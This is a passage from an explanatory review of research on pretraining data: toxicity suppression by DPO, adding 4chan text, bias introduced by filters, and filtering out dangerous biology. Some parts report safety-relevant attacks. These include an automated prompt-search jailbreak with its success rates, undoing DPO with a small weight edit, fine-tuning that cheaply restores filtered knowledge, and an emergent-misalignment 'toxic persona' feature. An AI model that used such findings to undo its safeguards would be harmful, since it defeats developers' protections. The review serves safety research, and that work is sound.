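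Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on four models, including GPT-2 medium and Llama-3.1-8B. In each original model, they set only the toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO and measured how far toxicity fell. The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and 3% in Llama. Most of DPO's reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced the toxic signal and the rest increased it, for a modest net reduction.

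So reduced activity in toxic neurons is a minor part of the explanation, especially in the larger models. But Yang and colleagues agree that DPO leaves the harmful capabilities in place, which they call "merely thinly masked". They infer this from how thinly the changes are spread. Lee and colleagues showed it directly by restoring the behaviour, but only in one small model. Commercial assistants also go through much more extensive post-training than preference training on a single kind of pair, and that might change a network more deeply. There is some evidence that later training can bring such traits back. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an internal "toxic persona" feature that becomes more active when developers fine-tune a model on incorrect advice.

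### A clearer concept of toxicity

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded from the work of Lee and colleagues that if post-training can't erase a model's knowledge of toxic text, it may be better to strengthen that knowledge so that later steps can find and suppress it more precisely.

Their reasoning rests on the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. (A feature is anything the network keeps track of, such as whether a text is in French or is insulting.) The features' directions can't then all be at right angles, and some must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

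entanglement of feature i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Each vector v is a feature's direction and has length 1. The result is 0 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 1 for a feature that shares a line with another. If the directions for toxicity and medical language have an overlap of 0.8, steering one unit away from toxicity also moves the activations 0.8 units along the medical direction. With an overlap of 0.4, the side effect is half as large.

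The researchers tested whether scarce data causes entanglement in a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions. Even the best arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions leaves some pair with an overlap of at least 0.43. They trained the network on artificial sequences from three sources, one rarer than the others, with four features each. The rare source's features were more entangled than the common ones, whose entanglement averaged about 0.8. As the rare source's share of the data grew, the entanglement of its features fell sharply towards that average.

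By analogy, a model trained on a corpus with little toxic text should learn a concept of toxicity that is entangled with other concepts, and adding some toxic text should reduce the entanglement. The toy result only shows a feature becoming less entangled as its frequency rises to match that of the others, so it gives no reason to expect a benefit from making toxicity more common than other subjects.

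### Adding 4chan posts to C4

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained language models with a billion parameters, using the openly published OLMo design. Each model's corpus included the same amount of text from C4, about 20 billion tokens, which served as the clean data. They added enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of restraint, to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the corpus. They trained each version twice, with different random starting points.

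Li and colleagues first checked whether the added posts had given the model a clearer representation of toxicity. Each model has 384 attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, and they trained a separate linear probe on each head to tell toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements. With 25% 4chan data, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). They give more weight to the increase in the number of heads with highly accurate probes, because those are the heads they steer. However, probe accuracy doesn't measure entanglement, because a probe can easily detect a feature that still overlaps with others. They measured entanglement only in the toy network.

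They then steered the 30 most accurate heads away from toxicity at three strengths. They compared this with putting an instruction to be respectful before the prompt, and with post-training, either by supervised fine-tuning on example answers or by DPO on general-purpose preference data. They used 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences chosen to draw out toxic endings. They graded the continuations with Perspective, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The loss, computed on ordinary web text, measures how much each treatment damages the model's general ability to predict language.

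| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
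| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic. Weak steering lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score by about 5 points and the 4chan model's by 33. Among the steered models, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. It rose with larger shares but stayed below the clean model's.

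The fairest way to compare the steered models is at equal loss, because enough steering will make almost any model less toxic by ruining its language. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the steered model typically gives the correct next token a little over half the probability it gave before. The same setting lowers the clean model's probability by about a quarter. Some of the very low toxicity scores may therefore come from text that no longer makes much sense.

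Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model give nearly the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen, scoring 8.2 against the clean model's 19.8, but has no advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts, where it scores 14.3 against 13.3. At lower losses, the 4chan model does somewhat better on both sets. The benefit may be so much larger on ToxiGen because the probes were trained on ToxiGen statements. Li and colleagues claim that the weakly steered 4chan model removes toxicity better than every baseline, but the strongly steered clean model scores much lower on Real Toxicity Prompts, at a higher loss.

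The DPO results are more convincing. After DPO, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model by 11 and 17 points on the two sets of prompts, and its loss was only 0.02 higher. After supervised fine-tuning, it was less toxic by only about 2 points on each set. DPO may benefit more from a clear concept of toxicity because it trains the model away from rejected answers, while supervised fine-tuning only supplies good ones. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

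The mixture formula explains only part of these results. When asked for respectful text, an ideal predictor that has seen both sources should give less weight to 4chan, so its output should approach the clean model's. But with this instruction, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean one. C4 contains some toxic text, and the 4chan model may have learned to treat it as similar to 4chan and suppressed both together. A clean model would have less basis for grouping such passages. This is speculation, though it would fit the idea of a sharper concept.

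### Small models and an extreme source

The main weakness of the design is that the models with 4chan data trained on more text in total, about a tenth more tokens in the 10% version. This happened because Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant so that no model lost clean data. They repeated one comparison with equal numbers of tokens, using academic questions from MMLU. Scores ranged from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20%, on a test where guessing gives 25%. This suggests that moderate amounts of 4chan data do little harm to general knowledge, but they report no equal-token comparison for toxicity.

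A further control would add the same quantity of harmless forum posts instead. Posts on 4chan are short, informal and conversational, and C4 probably contains relatively little text of that kind, so some of the benefit might come from training on more conversation rather than more abuse.

The results may also differ at larger scale. The models have a billion parameters and trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of what Reflection AI used for Beam. Gu and colleagues found that larger models can learn from sources too rare for smaller ones to pick up. A large model might therefore form a clear concept of toxicity from the toxic pages that remain in ordinary web text, and adding more would then gain nothing. Li and colleagues don't offer 10% as a general recommendation, and advise developers to find the right share by experiment. With two training runs per setting, the exact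 position of the minimum is also quite uncertain.

4chan is also an unusually pure and recognisable source of toxic text. In a general web corpus, toxic passages are scattered through pages on every subject, and many are subtler than a 4chan post. Longpre and colleagues' inverse filter is closer to a developer's choice about filtering such a corpus, since it raised the share of toxic documents without adding a new source. It improved the model's recognition of toxic text but increased its toxic writing by 15.6%, and they didn't test whether post-training would suppress that writing more easily.

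Li and colleagues also tried an automated attack that searches for prompts likely to draw out harmful answers. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of 200 test requests with the clean model and 82% with the 10% model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The steered models differ by only 15 requests, which could easily be due to chance. Strong steering also damages the model's language more than any other setting.

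The benefit also depends on the treatment staying in place. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without steering, and the base model is more toxic because it was trained on 4chan. Preference training is harder to switch off, but Lee and colleagues reversed it in GPT-2 with a small edit. Li and colleagues didn't measure how easily further fine-tuning would restore the toxicity of their treated models, which matters more for an openly released model than the scores in the table.

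Filtering doesn't reliably solve this problem either. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that several variants of a model pre-trained on data filtered for harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. It also cites two studies in which filtered models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to defeat with adversarial prompts than unfiltered ones. Its own filters did give lasting protection against dangerous scientific knowledge, and it suggests that toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests differ from such knowledge in this respect. One plausible reason is that a few examples can teach a model to be rude, while replacing technical knowledge takes a lot of text.

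More recent work still finds direct benefits from cleaning. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites toxic passages before training instead of deleting them, and reports that this made the resulting models substantially less toxic with a negligible effect on other tasks. The models' writing became slightly worse, however, and stronger rewriting can make it more cautious and formulaic, with less sarcasm and emotional force. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, whose clean base model was also less toxic before any treatment. Developers have good reason to remove toxic text if they plan to release a base model or if users will fine-tune the model themselves. The case for keeping toxic text applies to developers who control the post-training and the finished system, and so far the evidence for it comes mainly from small models.

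## Social bias in the data, and bias that filters add

A toxicity filter can work because abuse is concentrated in particular documents. Stereotypes are spread much more thinly. A model can learn one from how often words occur together across millions of pages, even if almost none of those pages is offensive, so deleting the offensive ones may barely weaken the stereotype.

In a hypothetical corpus, 10,000 sentences use a pronoun to refer to a nurse. Abusive pages contain 200 of these sentences, and the gender imbalance in those 200 is worse than in the rest.

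| | "She" | "He" | Share of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw corpus | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90.0% |
| Abusive pages | 190 | 10 | 95.0% |
| Cleaned corpus | 8,810 | 990 | 89.9% |

An ideal predictor reproduces these frequencies, so even a filter that found every abusive page would lower the predictor's probability of "she" by only about 0.1 percentage points. In the mixture formula, nearly all of the stereotype comes from the good source G, and cleaning reduces only the weight of the bad source. Balancing the pronouns by deletion would mean removing 8,000 of the 9,000 sentences with "she" and everything else on their pages. A developer could instead change "she" to "he" in 4,000 sentences and keep every page.

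It is debatable whether the 90% is a bias, since it describes the profession accurately if nine in ten nurses are women. A model goes wrong when it applies that summary to an individual and ignores what the text says about that person. WinoBias, a common test of this, uses sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The context implies that "she" is the developer. If a model answers correctly when the pronoun is "he" but chooses the designer when it is "she", it is following a stereotype instead of the sentence's meaning.

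### Changing the pronouns

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested whether pronoun frequencies cause gender bias. Pythia is a set of openly published models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Its developers saved each model many times during training, so researchers can rerun the later part of training with different data.

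The researchers went back to the point where 21 billion tokens, or 7% of the training, remained, and finished training on the same documents in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They did this for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion model, they also tried replacing the pronouns over the last 21% of training. Each altered model is unusually well matched to its original, because only the pronouns in the training data differ.

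The first test of bias was an adapted version of WinoBias, in which the model read a sentence about two workers and chose whether "him" or "her" could replace one of them. A score of 1 means that it always chose the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means no preference for the stereotype. The second test, CrowS-Pairs, pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped version and counts how often the model assigns the stereotyped one a higher probability.

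The altered models were less biased on both tests at every size. On WinoBias, the effect grew with size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. On CrowS-Pairs, the larger models started out more biased and also improved more. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning correlations in their data, so changing those correlations affects them more. Changing the pronouns only slightly reduced the models' general ability to predict text.

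The shift is surprisingly large. Suppose the Pile, the corpus used for Pythia, uses "he" for movers 90% of the time. If all training text had equal influence, replacing every "he" in the last 7% would only reduce that figure to about 84%, and "him" would still be the model's more likely output. The reversal in the largest model suggests that text seen late in training has more influence than the same amount of earlier text.

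Part of the improvement on WinoBias may also come from a general preference for "her" rather than a weaker link between particular jobs and genders. A model that always answered "her" would score about 0.5 if the test had equal numbers of male- and female-stereotyped jobs. Replacing every masculine pronoun also creates a new imbalance, so the experiment is more useful as a test of cause and effect than as a way to clean data.

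Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, ran a more targeted version on OLMo 2, a newer open model, at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They looked for professions on which a partly trained model was biased, meaning it interpreted a WinoBias sentence correctly with the stereotyped pronoun but not with the other one. They then found the documents that mentioned those professions in the next stretch of training text and changed "he" to "she" for male-stereotyped professions and "she" to "he" for female-stereotyped ones.

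Their test gave the model a pronoun and asked which of two professions it referred to, so a general preference for "her" couldn't produce a good score. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that match the stereotype and sentences that contradict it. This difference shrank for both kinds of profession and at both sizes. They repeated each run three times and compared the results with repeated runs on the unaltered text, because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

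In this experiment, the smaller model was more biased and improved more, the reverse of the pattern in Pythia. But the 1-billion-parameter model trained on altered text for 500 steps, starting at step 5,500, and the 7-billion-parameter model for only 150 steps, starting at step 2,000. Pythia is better evidence on the effect of size because its models received the same treatment. Both OLMo runs also came very early in pre-training, and we can't tell from either how long the improvement would last if ordinary text followed.

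Nadkarni and colleagues ran a similar experiment on facts, which gives an idea of how widely an association is spread. They took facts that a model normally learned in a certain stretch of training, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They then replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". This affected 0.5 to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer to that type of question. The model stopped learning the facts completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which was 17 to 44% of the text.

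Some of the remaining knowledge may have come from earlier text, which was left unchanged. Still, the documents that most obviously teach an association seem to account for only part of it. If the same is true of stereotypes, a filter that deletes explicit statements such as "women can't be engineers" would leave much of the association in place. Developers can edit the text to weaken the association, but only if they already know which one to look for. Swapping pronouns is easy, but no comparable swap removes the assumption that a person from a certain country is poor, or that people with a certain political view are ignorant.

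### Prejudice that appears only through dialect

Developers often leave such associations to post-training. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found that post-training can change how a model talks about a group without changing how it judges members of that group. The researchers gave models texts in African American English and in standardised American English and asked what the writer was like. The texts didn't mention the writer's race.

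The models attributed more negative traits to writers of African American English and matched them with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models were also more likely to convict these writers and sentence them to death. When asked directly about Black people, models trained on human feedback gave much more favourable descriptions. This training had reduced open prejudice but left covert prejudice largely intact.

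One plausible reason is that raters notice an insulting remark about a racial group but rarely compare a model's answers to the same question in two dialects. Post-training can then teach the model what to say when race comes up, while the model still links dialect to status in other contexts. Lee and colleagues similarly found that preference training can bypass a toxic mechanism without removing it, although Hofmann and colleagues tested behaviour and did not look inside the models.

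They didn't vary the pre-training data either, so their study can't show which documents the models learned these associations from. The newest model they tested was GPT-4, and assistants have since gone through much more post-training. But a current model's polite answer to a direct question about race would still be weak evidence that it treats speakers of different dialects alike. Checking for equal treatment requires a test in which only the dialect changes.

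### How a filter for sexual images removed women

Filters can also make data more biased than it was. The clearest case involves DALL·E 2, a 2022 model that draws pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. OpenAI set the classifiers to catch nearly all such images, accepting that they would remove many others too. They removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed images didn't break the company's content rules.

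OpenAI checked the filters by training two matched models of an earlier design called GLIDE, one on the unfiltered pictures and one on the filtered set. The model trained on the filtered set produced less explicit and violent content, as intended, but also fewer images of women. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than women, while the filtered model produced images of men almost exclusively.

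The captions helped to explain this, because filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in them but "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggests that the original collection may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* mentions both factors again for the next version of the model.

These percentages seem small for such a visible effect. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common at first, the share of "woman" among the two would have dropped from 50% to about 48%. A model may magnify such a difference. Biderman and colleagues describe it as well established that models tend to have more extreme social biases than their data. The overall count could also hide larger losses among some kinds of images, such as pictures of women at work that a classifier mistook for sexual content.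 OpenAI doesn't report how many images it examined for the CEO prompt, so the example is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a filter takes a collection with equal numbers of cats and dogs and removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, leaving twice as many cats as dogs. Doubling the loss on every dog picture restores the balance, because it has the same effect as showing each one twice.

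In a real collection, nobody knows in advance which categories a filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, using equal numbers from each. The image's weight was

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

In the illustration, dogs are 1/2 of the unfiltered pictures and 1/3 of the filtered ones. A dog picture therefore has a 60% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, and its weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Cats are 1/2 of the unfiltered pictures and 2/3 of the filtered ones, which gives a weight of 0.75. Each dog picture then counts twice as much as each cat picture, which restores the equal split of the unfiltered set.

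The classifier must be fairly crude for this to work. Removing some images increases each remaining image's share of the dataset by the same factor, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give all the remaining images the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad categories but not the filter's exact rule.

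With the new weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their values in the unfiltered captions. After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with these weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples where the bias had appeared.

The correction aims only to undo the filter's side effect, so it leaves in place the bias of the unfiltered model, which also drew more men than women as chief executives. It also can't replace what the filter removed. If a filter removes every picture of women in a certain setting, reweighting the remaining pictures won't teach the model what the missing ones showed.

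### Whose names disappear from filtered text

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, looked for a similar effect in text. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl and identified the people named in them. Using information from Wikidata, a public database, they sorted these people by gender and origin. Their "postcolonial" group consists of people with origins in formerly colonised countries, including minorities in Western countries such as African Americans. They then ran seven filters and recorded the percentage of mentions that each one removed:

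| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list, mainly sexual words | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list, mainly slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
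| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to OpenWebText (pages popular on Reddit) | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed women at a higher rate than men. The Dolma and profanity-check classifiers removed Western women at three to four times the rate of Western men, while the difference with Perspective was negligible. The two quality filters, which are based on similarity to a reference collection, removed men at a higher rate than women.

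The occupations of the people mentioned in the removed text suggest a cause much like OpenAI's first explanation. Men whose mentions the harm filters removed had roughly the same occupations as men in the whole sample. Among Western women, the most frequently removed occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common in the sample. For postcolonial women, models were also prominent among the removed mentions but not in the original text. Women are named more often than men in pornographic text, so removing it, as a developer may well want to do, removes more text about women than about men.

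However, these unequal rates change the overall balance very little. Women accounted for only 21.5% of the mentions before any filtering. The Shutterstock list, the harm filter that removed the most text, would lower their share to about 21.2%, while the OpenWebText filter would raise it to about 24.7%. The imbalance in the raw web is far larger than any imbalance the harm filters add. The harm filters could still have a considerable effect within a narrower subject, such as sexual health, where a large share of the pages contain a listed word.

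The quality filters don't remedy harm either, despite the higher share of women. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the sentences flagged by the word lists or toxicity classifiers. The Wikipedia filter also kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than the rest. This fits the finding by Longpre and colleagues that quality filtering doesn't make a model's writing less toxic.

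The harm filters often disagree about what to remove. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. The word lists target different kinds of content, and Hatebase's most frequent matches included the phrase "married to". A developer who changes filters may therefore change which people the corpus leaves out, even if the total removed stays about the same.

A later audit by Stranisci and colleagues covered ordinary words for groups as well as the names of known people. It compared only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among these, the Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. The difference was larger between sentences that mentioned transgender people (76.8%) and those that mentioned cisgender people (48.5%). The other three filters showed little or no difference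 between women and men, and one of them, Hatebase, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

These percentages show which filter was responsible for a removal. They don't give the chance that a web sentence about a woman will be removed, because the comparison leaves out all the sentences that no filter flagged. The paper concludes that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups, but for gender the evidence points mainly to the list of sexual words. Such a list removes discussions of sex education and transgender health care along with pornographic advertisements, because it can't distinguish between them.

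The same list flagged 99.3% of the already flagged sentences that mentioned Central Americans. A rate this high may come from many near-identical pages, such as adult advertising that uses nationalities as search terms. If so, the rate reflects how the web uses those words more than any hostility to Central Americans in the list. Either way, filtering with the list would remove those mentions from a model's training data.

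People may also disagree about whether removing a text helps or harms the group it concerns. The two annotators in the later audit recorded the risks of keeping and of removing each text. For texts about race, they cited objectification as a reason to remove 32 and the loss of group representation as a reason to keep 37. For political texts, they cited slanted framing as a reason to remove 17 and the loss of a viewpoint as a reason to keep 54. Deleting every text that someone considers biased would therefore also change which political views the data contains.

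Both audits count mentions of groups, not texts written by their members. Neither involved training a model on the filtered corpora, so they don't show how much a model's behaviour would change. OpenAI's experiment suggests that it could change more than the counts imply, but that experiment used images and a filter that removed 5% of the data, while most of the harm filters for text removed less than 1% of the mentions.

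Developers can at least measure the side effects of filtering easily, by counting mentions of different groups before and after, as OpenAI did with its captions. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing such figures with every word list. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found few attempts to measure such effects. One exception was the Dolma team, which checked its toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

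## Dangerous knowledge removed before training

A model can still learn a stereotype after many pages containing it are deleted, because millions of others remain. Technical knowledge has far fewer sources. A laboratory technique may appear in only a handful of papers, and if a filter removes them, the model may have no other way to learn it. Experiments with matched pairs of models support this. Models trained on filtered text do clearly worse than those trained on unfiltered text on questions about the removed subject, but about as well on general tests, which contain few such questions.

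### Filtering out one part of biology

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed of these experiments. Researchers at EleutherAI (a group that builds and publishes open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from DCLM, a web corpus already filtered for quality. The last 50 billion were a midtraining stage with more scientific papers and practice questions. One model trained on all of this text, and the others trained on filtered versions, with a small part of the filtered text repeated to reach the same total, so a difference in the amount of training can't explain the results.

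The researchers wanted to remove the knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by experts. Its questions cover background knowledge that someone planning a biological attack might need. Because the answers are harmless in themselves, researchers can publish their results, but the test therefore measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from research papers on the subject. On labelled test documents, this stage caught 98% of those on the target subject, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were about something else. The second stage ran a classifier on the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

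The "strong" filter used only the word list. It removed 8.42% of the documents from pre-training and 9.36% from midtraining. The "weak" filter was identical in pre-training but added the classifier in midtraining, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%. Even with the classifier, the filter made some obvious mistakes, removing an article about a basketball tournament that Covid-19 had cut short, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer.

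Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. A model that always picked the longest answer would score 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing gives 25%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a completion version, in which the model never saw the options together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

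| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Removed biology, completion | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

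On the completion version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On multiple choice, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, though part of that may be skill at taking tests. The general scores barely changed, apart from a 7-point rise on LAMBADA with the weak filter. That rise is probably weak evidence about the effect of filtering, because LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points when the researchers trained two of the models further on exam questions.

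The extra practice tested another explanation for the lower biology scores, that the filter had removed exam-style text and left the models with too little exposure to the format. Practice on almost 99,000 questions from other subjects raised the biology scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by about 2 points each. The gap between them remained, so the filtered model had learned less biology.

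In a shorter account of *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers write that they were surprised that removing about a tenth of the data did so little harm. They concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That seems reasonable for the tests in the table, but a broad academic test could easily miss lost knowledge in a narrow, legitimate specialty such as vaccine research.

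### Anthropic's paired models

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. Their filter covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones.

The researchers compared several ways to score a document's harmfulness, from matching the names of dangerous items to prompting a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge the document. They had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless examples. The large model classified these best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94. Running the large model over an entire pre-training corpus would have cost too much, so they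 used the small model to score every document and tried using the large one as a second check.

The second check made the filter worse. Models trained on text filtered with this check scored slightly higher on the test of harmful knowledge than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the machine-written examples. A classifier's score on labelled examples is therefore a poor substitute for training a matched pair of models and testing both.

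They chose the small classifier alone and drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool, so that both models in a pair had the same number of training examples. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. They express the drop as a share of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

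The filter caused no significant drop in performance on prose, code, general knowledge or harmless questions about chemistry and biology. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some filter thresholds and falling at others.

By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 50% of the lead on multiple choice and 84% on the completion version. The two experiments used different questions and removed different subjects, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's filter was worse. Anthropic's unfiltered model was also less than 9 points above guessing, so it had little of this knowledge to lose.

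### Why filtering matters more for larger models

Filtering can remove only what the model would otherwise have learned. Gu and colleagues found that small models can fail to learn from a minor source that larger models do learn from, so removing such a source should matter more as models grow.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested this on protein language models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which researchers write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters in the string.

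The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. They trained some on a full public collection of protein sequences and others on filtered versions. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries.

One test was to predict how mutations affect a protein. The score measured how closely a model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory measurements, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. From the smallest model to the largest, the average score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both groups improved by about 0.23. The filter's effect on viral proteins was statistically significant only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The smaller models had apparently learned so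 little about viral mutations that removing the viral proteins barely lowered their scores on this test.

The effect on the loss was easier to detect and also grew with model size. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.161, so the model typically gave the correct amino acid about 15% less probability. The loss on other proteins changed by less than 0.01. Removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the entries, had almost two thirds as much effect on the viral protein loss. The unfiltered models were especially good at predicting one family within that group, so filtering had the most room to worsen predictions there.

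With these narrower filters, the damage was mostly limited to the removed virus families. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that their models needed data from a family to predict it well and didn't readily generalise from other families.

Language models follow the same trend. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With filtering, the largest models needed 7,000 times as much computing to learn the subject equally well. Removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents and did less damage to other abilities, presumably because it spares the harmless parts of a page.

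These results differ sharply from those of Nadkarni and colleagues on common facts such as capital cities, which models still learned from other text after the most obvious documents were removed. For rare technical facts, the rest of the corpus is not a good substitute, because in the mixture formula the answer to a specialised question depends almost entirely on the few documents on that subject.

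The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* had therefore learned from the biology papers, even though they made almost no difference to its general scores. The paper gives a similar reason for the weaker results of toxicity filters: rudeness requires no precise knowledge.

### How cheaply further training restores the knowledge

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it on the subject that the filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by fine-tuning its filtered models on expert-selected papers about the removed biology. After 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one.

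The researchers also applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen subject, to the unfiltered model. A small amount of fine-tuning on the biology papers restored the knowledge. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored it, but the same text did not change the filtered models' biology scores. We would expect this if circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge, much as preference training suppressed toxic writing in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

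In a news release from the University of Oxford (2025), co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That goes further than the evidence, because the filtered models did relearn some of the biology. The researchers also acknowledge in the paper that 305 million tokens is not very much. Anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers claim resistance to tampering, but they don't expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data.

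Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered protein models on the removed families until they matched, or very nearly matched, unfiltered models of the same size. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79 in rented computing. The fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at predicting other proteins, but this loss was small compared with the gain. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* similarly found that fine-tuning other biological models can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases.

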